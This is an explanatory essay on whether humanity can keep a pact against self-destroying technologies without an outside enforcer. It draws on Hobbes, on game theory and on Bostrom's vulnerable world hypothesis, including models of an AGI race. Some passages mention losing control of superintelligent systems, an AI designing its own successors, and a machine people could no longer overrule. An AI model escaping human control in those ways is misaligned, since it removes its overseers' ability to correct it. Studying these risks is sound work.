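# Can humanity bind itself to a pact against destruction by its own technology, with no outside enforcer?

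## What would it mean for humanity to bind itself, and what is an external enforcer?

Humans can now build things that could kill a large part of their own species. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example, and many researchers would add engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence. One possible response is a pact, in which the parties agree to give up actions that each might otherwise want to take. The parties may be states, companies, laboratories or individuals, and the pact need not be a legal treaty. Courts and police can enforce most agreements within a country, but nothing comparable exists to enforce one that covers all of humanity, so the parties would have to uphold it themselves. Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether people can do that.

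A pact can fail even if every party wants it to succeed. A technology dangerous enough to need a pact usually also offers benefits such as wealth or military power, and a party that breaks the pact while the others keep it may get all of those benefits for itself. Each party also knows that the others face the same temptation, and that keeping the pact while a rival breaks it may be the worst outcome. The stakes may also rise with time. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now.

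### Hobbes on promises without a sword

The best-known argument that pacts fail without an outside enforcer comes from *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who had lived through his country's collapse into civil war. He imagines people with no government, a condition later writers call the state of nature. They are roughly equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others, so nobody is safe through strength alone.

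Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel among such people: competition for gain, "diffidence" (his word for distrust) and the love of glory. Distrust does the most damage to promises. A person content to live within modest bounds cannot tell which neighbours feel the same, and some of them enjoy conquest for its own sake. The reasonable course is therefore to strike first, which Hobbes calls anticipation. The result is war, which he defines as any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days, whether or not it is raining at the moment.

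Promises do not help much here. When two people agree to do something later, one has to go first, and Hobbes says that person "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger unless people fear some power that can punish them. He adds that the suspicion that releases someone from a promise must rest on a new fact, since a fear that did not stop him from making the promise cannot excuse him from keeping it. But in the state of nature each person judges his own fears, so this restriction does little to make people keep their promises.

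"Covenants, without the sword, are but words," Hobbes writes in the seventeenth chapter of *Leviathan*. If a great multitude could keep to justice with no common power over it, he reasons, then so could all mankind, and no one would need government. He plainly thinks this absurd. Bees and ants can live together without a ruler, he argues, because unlike people they do not compete for honour or think themselves wiser than the rest and fit to reform the group.

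Hobbes's remedy is to create an enforcer. Every person agrees with every other to hand over the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, which then has enough strength to frighten them all into peace. Hobbes calls this sovereign a "mortal god". Moehler (2009) explains in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* that the citizens contract only with one another, not with the sovereign, which receives its power as a free gift. But the citizens still create the sovereign by agreement, so at least one agreement has to work without an enforcer before Hobbes's enforcer can exist. The alternative he allows is conquest, where the victor spares people's lives in return for obedience. Conquest requires no prior trust, but it is hardly a case of people binding themselves.

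Hobbes saw that his argument applied to governments too. He wrote that kings stand towards one another in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointing and eyes fixed, forts on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, this passage has made him the representative "realist" in the study of international relations. Yet he did not think that states needed a sovereign of their own. He observed that armed rulers protect the industry of their subjects, so the misery of individuals without government does not follow. This was reasonable for forts and cannon, but it is much less reassuring for weapons that could destroy the subjects and their industry together. Such weapons put states in something like the position of Hobbes's individuals, whom anyone might kill.

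### The Foole's objection

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes also gives a voice to the person who sees no reason to keep a promise once breaking it benefits him, whom he calls the Foole. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that the line introducing him, "The fool hath said in his heart, there is no such thing as justice", paraphrases a Psalm in which the fool says that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole does not believe in God either, so fear of divine punishment gives him no reason to keep his promises. He accepts that promises exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but he doubts that breaking them is always unreasonable, especially when he would gain something, such as a kingdom, that puts him beyond the power of everyone else.

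Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the person could foresee, so a treacherous gamble that succeeds by luck was still a bad gamble. He adds that nobody can survive in a dangerous world without allies. Someone who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members make mistakes, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on them continuing to do so.

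This is a good argument, and it contains the basic idea behind most later theories of cooperation without a ruler. But it has two limits that matter a great deal for dangerous technologies. First, Hobbes restricts it to cases where the other side has already performed or some power can compel performance, so it offers no assurance to the party that must disarm first. Second, it depends on breaches becoming known. Moehler cites work by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf that supports Hobbes's conclusion, but that work assumes everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. That assumption fails where a laboratory can hide what it is doing.

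Hobbes's reply to the Foole also assumes that someone who breaks a covenant will still need allies, but in the Foole's best case, seizing a throne, he would not. Hobbes says only that success there "cannot reasonably be expected", and that a usurper teaches others to do the same to him. These are claims about the odds in seventeenth-century politics. A technology that gave its first owner a lasting advantage over everyone else could change those odds. A party might then attempt a breakout, rushing from compliance to the forbidden capability before the others can respond.

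### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to state the problem more exactly. Its most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, which grew out of work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two parties each decide whether to keep a pact or break it, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the table gives the result for the party whose choice appears on the left, and higher numbers are better.

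| | The other keeps faith | The other breaks faith |
|---|---|---|
| Keep faith | 3 | 0 |
| Break faith | 5 | 1 |

If the other party keeps the pact, breaking it yields 5 and keeping it yields 3. If the other party breaks the pact, breaking it yields 1 and keeping it yields 0. Breaking is better in both cases, so two parties who reason this way both break the pact and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they could have had. Better communication will not change this, because even a party that felt certain the other would keep the pact would do better to break it.

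Lowering the 5 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, makes this an assurance game. A party that expects the other to keep faith now prefers to do the same, since keeping faith yields 3 and breaking it yields 2. A party that expects a breach still prefers to break, since that yields 1 rather than 0. The game is also called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both parties keep faith and one in which both break it. Both prefer the first, but neither can reach it without trusting the other.

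How much trust is enough depends on the payoffs. Here, keeping the pact is the better bet if the chance that the other party will keep it is above one half. If the temptation were 2.5, that chance would have to exceed two thirds. Adding parties makes things much harder if a single breach ruins the result for everyone who kept the pact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of one polluter spoiling a lake. With the original threshold of one half and ten parties deciding independently, each would have to be about 93 per cent reliable before keeping the pact became the better bet for any of them. With a hundred, the figure is 99.3 per cent.

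Scholars disagree about which game fits Hobbes's state of nature. Moehler lists John Rawls and David Gauthier among those who read it as a prisoner's dilemma played once, and Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton among those who read it as one played repeatedly. He himself argues for the assurance game. Hobbes's second law of nature gives him good support, since it tells people to lay down their right to all things "when others are so too", meaning when others are also willing. But the lovers of conquest in the thirteenth chapter seem to be playing a prisoner's dilemma. The state of nature probably contains both kinds of people, and those who would be content with peace cannot tell who is who. This matters in practice because inspections and reassurance may be all that the parties to an assurance game need, while in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change the payoffs first.

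Sometimes the technology itself changes the payoffs. If a weapon or a machine would destroy whoever built it along with everyone else, building it first is worth very little, and a party that understands this no longer expects a payoff of 5 for doing so. But parties may disagree about the danger, and one that believes it can control the technology will still expect the 5, even if the others expect a catastrophe.

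### Above, among and within

Otherwise the parties have to rely on enforcement, which lowers the value of a breach. In the table, any penalty greater than 2 on a lone breaker is enough. If the parties only sometimes detect a breach, the penalty must be proportionally heavier. In an example from Moehler with slightly different payoffs, keeping the pact together is worth 4, an undetected breach 6 and a detected one −2. A three-in-eight chance of detection lowers the average value of cheating to 3, which is less than the value of keeping the pact.

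A power above the parties can impose the penalty, as Hobbes's sovereign does. Suppose this power takes 3 points from anyone who breaks faith, whatever the other party has done. The 5 becomes 2 and the 1 becomes −2, so keeping faith is now better in every case. The parties need to trust only that the power will act. Hobbes wrote that once a common power exists, the fear of going first is no longer reasonable.

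The parties can also enforce a pact themselves, by retaliating, withdrawing cooperation or expelling the offender. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports that political theorists often assume promises against strong temptation need an "external agent" to enforce them. Its experiments tested an "internal sword", meaning punishment by the group's own members. Mutual punishment is weaker than punishment from above when the others have also broken the pact, because there may be nobody left who is willing to punish. The 1 in the table therefore stays at 1, and the parties are in an assurance game, where they still depend on what they expect of each other. But the table describes a single encounter, and parties who will meet again have further ways to deter a breach.

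Last, enforcement can come from within each party. Conscience and pride can hold a person to a promise, though Hobbes thought the pride of a man who scorns to break his word "too rarely found to be presumed on". A state can be held to its promise by domestic courts and voters, and by officials who might refuse an order or reveal a secret programme. A law against building some device is therefore enforcement from within if the parties to the pact are states, and from above if they are the companies that must obey it.

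An external enforcer is a power that can compel all the parties and is not one of them. Neither mutual punishment nor conscience counts as one. Whether an institution counts depends on who the parties are. A world state would be external to the states beneath it but not to humanity, since people would have to create and staff it, and some of them might capture it. Only something non-human could be external to humanity, such as a god or perhaps a machine that people had built and could no longer overrule.

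The question in its strictest form therefore does not rule out world government, which would be one way for humanity to bind itself. But a world government would still need some good conduct that nobody enforces, because in any purely human arrangement some people at the top answer to nobody above them. This follows from Hobbes's reasoning about limits on a sovereign, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out. If a further authority judges whether the sovereign has overstepped, then either that authority is also limited and needs a judge of its own, and so on without end, or it is unlimited and has become the real sovereign.

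### When a pact succeeds

A pact against self-destruction succeeds if it covers everyone able to cause the disaster, if breaches are rare or the other parties catch them in time, and if it lasts as long as the danger does. A pact that fails this strict standard may still be worth having, for example because it delays a disaster by twenty years.

The economist Eric Neumayer (2001), in *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation can ...*, separates two kinds of free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. A country can stay out of an agreement, or it can sign and then not comply. With no authority above states, nobody can force a country to join or comply. An agreement can then hold only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a violation.

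A country that stays out of a weapons pact may do much more harm than one that stays out of an environmental agreement, which mostly just pollutes while others pay to cut back. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes what he calls the foul-dealer, whose defection leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His main example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is disarmament, where a lone holdout can subjugate everyone who has given up their arms. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma above, where a party that keeps the pact while the other breaks it gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had with no pact. Parties who fear a holdout therefore have good reason not to join until everyone who matters has joined.

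"In time" is also a harder condition to meet here than in ordinary agreements. If a fishing village discovers in the autumn that someone overfished in the spring, it can fine him and let the stock recover. Punishment after a catastrophe can't repair the damage, and it deters only those who expect that they and their judges will survive. The interval that matters runs from when others can detect a breach to when they can no longer stop it.

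On duration, Hobbes warned that people who unite for a single battle or war go back to fighting one another once they have no common enemy, or no longer agree on who the enemy is. The danger from a technology has no natural end, because people who know how to build something can build it again. A pact against it therefore has to survive changes of government and generations who never saw why their predecessors were afraid.

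## Which technologies would need a pact, and who would have to be bound?

Who has to join a pact depends on who could cause the disaster. A few governments could agree to give up a weapon that only a superpower can build, but an agreement between governments would do little about one that a student could assemble at home. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known attempt to sort technologies this way. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopaedia entry on an effective altruism website, traces an early version of the worry behind it to a speech that Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

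### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than wise policy.

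The vulnerable world hypothesis is roughly the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is the claim that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom sets the bar well below extinction because he wants to know when a danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Someone who values national sovereignty, for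 example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less the world as it is now, and it has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
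- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Anarchy" here includes states' inability to prevent every crime within their borders, as well as the absence of a ruler over states. Bostrom points out that murders still happen in well-governed countries. Societies can survive that failure rate, but they could not if each murderer could destroy a city.

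Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Mass destruction within anyone's reach

The most obvious kind of black ball is a technology that would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, and his example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded many other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and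 researchers abroad would have found the answer anyway.

If one person in a million would use such a weapon, about 8,000 people alive today would, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if building one small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions in that time, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

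Hobbes argued that even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest. With a technology like this, the weakest person could kill everyone, so the pact would have to bind everyone, including people who would never agree to it. Promises between states not to use the technology would make little difference, because states are not the likely users. A pact among states would help only if each state agreed to police its own population. If a single release could kill billions, one state's refusal would leave people everywhere at risk, even if every other state complied.

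A pact may be easier just after the discovery, when using the technology still takes special equipment and training. For a few years, everyone who would have to be bound might work in one type of laboratory, and closer screening of applicants could then reduce the risk considerably.

Changing people's motives would help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of destructive people (the "apocalyptic residual") might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how many of them it would take to cause a disaster with a new technology. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that 10,000 destructive people exist. Reducing them to 5,000 prevents disaster only if more than 5,000 are needed, and the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent.

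### A safe first strike

Some technologies would be dangerous because they give powerful actors a strong incentive to use them. Bostrom calls this a Type-2a vulnerability and illustrates it with a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and hit back, which made attacking first unattractive. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, warheads easy to destroy and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would have survived fairly well, or expected to, while the other would have been wiped out. Hobbes's anticipation, attacking for fear of being attacked, would then be enough to start a war, even if neither government wanted to destroy the other.

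Only a handful of states, possibly two, would have to be bound here, so a pact among states could be enough. Whether it would hold depends on why a state would strike first. If it would do so only to avoid being hit, the states are in an assurance game, and inspections might reassure them. Bostrom notes that Finland and Sweden would have little trouble with such a weapon. But he also considers a version in which states would gain from conquest, perhaps because new technology has made land or raw materials much more valuable. That is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not solve it. Bostrom and van der Merwe (2021) add in a later restatement, *How vulnerable is the world?*, that if the weapons were easy to hide, the parties could not design a verification scheme they trusted.

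Better domestic policing does little to solve this problem and may make it worse. As Bostrom observes, the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with firm control over taxes, conscription and propaganda.

Type-2a harm can also come from a gamble rather than an attack. In Bostrom's example, developers race to build superintelligent machines, and the leader may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. The parties to a pact could then include companies, which governments can bind by ordinary law if the governments first agree among themselves.

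### Many people each doing a little harm

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is in reality, so the world faces warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. Nobody could destroy civilisation alone, but drivers and electricity users would each contribute a trivial amount to a catastrophe that none of them wanted. Bostrom calls this a Type-2b vulnerability.

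Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that half. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent, this would avert disaster only if the actual saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

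Limiting dangerous emissions requires billions of people to change their behaviour, but a pact among states could bring about most of that change. Governments can tax or ban the activities that cause emissions. They do not have to stop every offender beforehand, because emissions take time to build up to dangerous levels and polluters can be penalised afterwards. The hard part is getting enough states to pay for cuts when each would prefer to benefit from cuts made by others.

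### A danger nobody foresees

Bostrom's remaining category, Type-0, covers technologies with a hidden risk of destroying civilisation by accident. In his "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis could contain a mistake. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Scientists on the wartime bomb project had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

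Parties can't make a pact against a specific danger when nobody knows it exists. By Bostrom's definition of this category, the key actors would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the risks. The parties could, however, agree on a procedure in advance. For instance, they might promise not to create physical conditions without precedent in nature until independent reviewers had checked the safety calculations. Independence matters because, as Bostrom notes, people who fund science may care more about satisfying curiosity than the public does, and the public pays for the research and shares the risk.

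The pact would have to bind the few teams working at the frontier, along with their funders. An agreement among states could reach most of them, but it would need to cover them all, because one laboratory's caution achieves little if less cautious ones go ahead. Almost every experiment the procedure delayed would turn out to have been harmless, so it would be hard to keep people committed to it.

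### Is there a black ball?

All of this matters much less if the urn contains no black balls. The economist Robin Hanson, in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), responded to a prepublication version of Bostrom's paper. People in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs or hacking, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing this. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons require large support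 teams.

This is a good reason to doubt that the world had been moving steadily towards "easy nukes", at least up to 2018. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could break suddenly from past trends. Someone extrapolating from the power of explosives up to 1938 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Sandberg's point about support teams also does not apply to a safe first strike, since governments can afford large teams.

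Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology and its risks, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. People there might never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could ignite the sand with a little oxygen and an intense spark, and the fire would spread everywhere because burning magnesium takes oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example proves little about any real planet. But it shows why a long record of safety may be poor evidence of future safety, because the planet is safe only until research teaches its inhabitants how to ignite the sand.

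Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two as ends of a continuum. Nobody can test either in the usual way, because they concern every technology people might ever develop, and building a black ball to settle the matter would be dangerous. Nielsen says that he implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious without giving an argument. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't establish that the world is vulnerable. At most, these arguments support Bostrom's own position that nobody should be confident either way.

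### Governing invention at its source

Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as a way to avoid dangerous technologies. He uses "technology" broadly, to include ideas and ways of organising people, so a complete halt would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom does favour giving up particular lines of research. One is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could also let smaller plants produce bomb material at lower cost. He recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks and tools for detecting secret weapons programmes. Even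 if everything that can be invented eventually will be, it helps to have a vaccine before someone engineers the disease. He adds that delaying a dangerous technology by only a month could matter if it would pose a danger every month until defences are ready.

This policy can start without a pact, because a single researcher or funder can decide to work on defences. But Bostrom addresses his advice to people who care altruistically about the long term, and Nielsen thinks altruism is not enough. Safety is close to a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. Nielsen suggests changing the incentives, perhaps with a tax on dangerous AI, somewhat like a carbon tax. Competing countries would then have to agree on the tax, which brings back the problem of free-riding. Bostrom concedes that the policy does not solve cases where defence remains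 much harder than attack.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković wants to go further in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a random draw and then tries to control the results with surveillance and policing. Ćirković thinks it would make more sense to direct invention itself. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show which ones are black balls so that people could avoid inventing them. He compares the task to repairing a car, whose owner doesn't despair at its tens of thousands of parts but takes it to a mechanic who knows how they fit together.

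Bostrom accepts that the urn is a crude model and that some foresight is possible. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or elastic bands that link one discovery to the next. But a mechanic can learn from thousands of broken cars, while we have no past cases of a civilisation destroyed by its own invention. A good map of dangerous technologies would also be a list of the most dangerous things to build. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can raise the risk by spreading such information, and Nielsen thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to start what became leading AI companies. Even a perfect map would not stop people from building the technologies on it, so they would still need a pact.

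### Policing and global governance

Bostrom finds only limited promise in restricting technology or changing human motives, and then turns to the two gaps in the semi-anarchic condition. Preventive policing would close the gap within states. In its most extreme form, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene before anyone can finish a weapon. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

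Ćirković adds that heavy surveillance might create more of the people governments want to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in the Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. If halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk only a little, a moderate increase should raise it only a little. The same reasoning limits how much Ćirković's own remedy, deradicalising people, could reduce the risk.

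Global governance would close the gap between states. It would deal with a safe first strike by forbidding every state to use the weapon, and it could compel reluctant states to police their own populations. It need not involve an external enforcer. Bostrom and van der Merwe say that a world government or a sufficiently powerful single state would count as effective global governance, and so would "a highly robust system of inter-state cooperation". They take no position on which is best. Such a system of cooperation would be a self-enforcing agreement among states, though a very demanding one, because it would have to hold even when states had strong incentives to cheat or not to sign.

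Bostrom says that his vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to strengthen both surveillance and global governance, and that the reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons on the other side, and he says almost nothing about those because he considers them well known. Critics often take him to be recommending mass surveillance, which overstates his position. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* slightly understates it, objecting that he claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. Hanson replies to Bostrom that someone who looks for new advantages of stronger governance should look for new disadvantages too. He also cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law", since extreme but unlikely scenarios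 can favour less governance as well as more.

For now, Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, these include background checks on laboratory staff and allowing only a few closely monitored companies to synthesise DNA, so that customers order it instead of buying their own machines. He doubts that the broader measures can wait until a danger is obvious to everyone. A surveillance system would take years to build, and a dangerous recipe could spread within days of publication. International agreements can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another that had agreed may have changed its mind.

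## When can an agreement hold with no one above the parties?

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each party did better by breaking the agreement because they met only once. States and companies usually deal with one another for years, so each can respond to a breach by refusing to cooperate later. Under some conditions, that threat is enough to keep the parties to a pact.

### Two parties that keep meeting

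Suppose two parties play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed last round. Both keep faith until one discovers that the other has broken it, and from then on both break faith for good. Game theorists call this plan a "grim trigger". The temptation payoff, T, goes to a party that breaks faith while the other keeps it. Each party gets the reward, R, when both keep faith and the punishment, P, when both break it. In the earlier table, T, R and P were 5, 3 and 1.

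The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. With a yearly δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end.

A party that always keeps faith gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T for k periods, until the other finds out, and P in every period after that. This is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping faith is therefore at least as good as cheating when

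R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, or equivalently δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in each period of secrecy, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls when it is discovered. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction is 2/4, or one half. If the other party discovers a breach after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes five periods, δ must be at least 0.87, and if it takes ten, 0.93. If δ is 0.9, the agreement can hold when discovery takes six periods but not when it takes seven. Better inspection can therefore partly make up for impatience.

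This is a simple case of what game theorists call the folk theorem. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if the game goes on indefinitely, but not if they all know when it will end. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both parties break the agreement then. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A pact with a fixed expiry date is weaker for this reason.

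The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It is also stable for both parties to always break the agreement, however patient they are. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm ends the pact forever, so parties with unreliable information may want shorter punishments, although these deter less. The economist Harstad finds that countries can reduce the need for long punishments by investing beforehand in technology that makes compliance cheaper, such as clean energy for a climate treaty. In the formula, this brings T closer to R.

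### A lead that ends the game

All of this assumes that the injured party can still punish a breach after discovering it. A dangerous technology might give whoever breaks the pact a permanent, decisive lead. The breaker would then keep receiving a payoff of about 5 and never face the punishment payoff of 1, so breaking the pact would be the better choice at any discount factor.

With these payoffs, an even chance of a decisive lead is enough to make the pact fail. Suppose a secret programme has a probability q of producing a decisive lead, and otherwise ends in discovery and the usual punishment. The condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q). If q is one quarter, δᵏ must be at least two thirds. If q is one half, δᵏ must be 1, which is impossible for a party that discounts the future at all.

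Many people who doubt that states could agree to limit artificial intelligence think that if one state broke the agreement, the others could not respond in time. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of these doubters before disagreeing with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement around superintelligence would be very unstable, because being months behind could mean being behind permanently. Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a state can build and keep in reserve to deter an attack. If the people most worried about AI are right, he says, then "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A state that had kept the pact would then have no time to build its own system in reply.

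The argument depends on how large and lasting the lead would be, and nobody has measured either. It also leaves out what rivals might do before the lead becomes decisive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round game between the United States and China in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, although both would do best by cooperating.

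In a RAND Corporation report, Abraham and colleagues use a repeated game to model the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economically and militarily important work. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, and the countries collect ordinary returns on their research and play again. If AGI arrives, the game ends. When p is close to 1, a pact to stay at the baseline can hold as long as both countries earn more from ordinary research when both go slowly than when both accelerate. When p is low, the payoff from AGI matters more and punishment in later rounds matters less.

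In this model, a pact becomes harder to keep as the breakthrough seems closer. The model may overstate how easy the pact is to keep, because p stays the same whether or not the countries accelerate. In reality, acceleration would presumably bring the breakthrough closer, leaving less time to punish a country that broke the pact.

### A disaster that would include the breaker

Some technologies might destroy the party that breaks the pact along with everyone else, which gives each party a reason to keep it. Suppose two parties meet only once, so neither can punish a breach later. Keeping the pact is worth 3 to each party if both keep it. Breaking it alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but there is a probability d of a disaster worth −95 to everybody. The average value of breaking it is therefore 5(1 − d) − 95d, or 5 − 100d, which equals 3 when the chance of disaster is 2 per cent. At any higher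 chance, each party does better by keeping the pact, as long as the other keeps it too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general version. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. Winning the race safely is worth W, and losing control of the system costs D. A side that builds alone does worse on average than if nobody builds when the chance of disaster is more than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the race is an assurance game, in which the "hard part is verification and assurance", according to the post.

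The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, which the post presents as an answer to Ash. But the harm from losing does affect how much trust the parties need, so two governments in an assurance game could still have good reason to race. In the example with a loss of 95, suppose that a second breach adds no further risk of disaster. When the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent, a party should comply only if it is about 91 per cent sure that the other will. At 3 per cent, it needs to be only about 49 per cent sure. But if a party that complies while its rival succeeds gets −10 instead of 0, the confidence needed at 3 per cent rises to 91 per cent.

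Whether an agreement can hold also depends partly on whether two attempts are more dangerous than one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) considers two players who each decide whether to let an AI system start designing its own successors. Going ahead brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to each player. If the damage from two attempts adds up, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1. When r is above 1, each player does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

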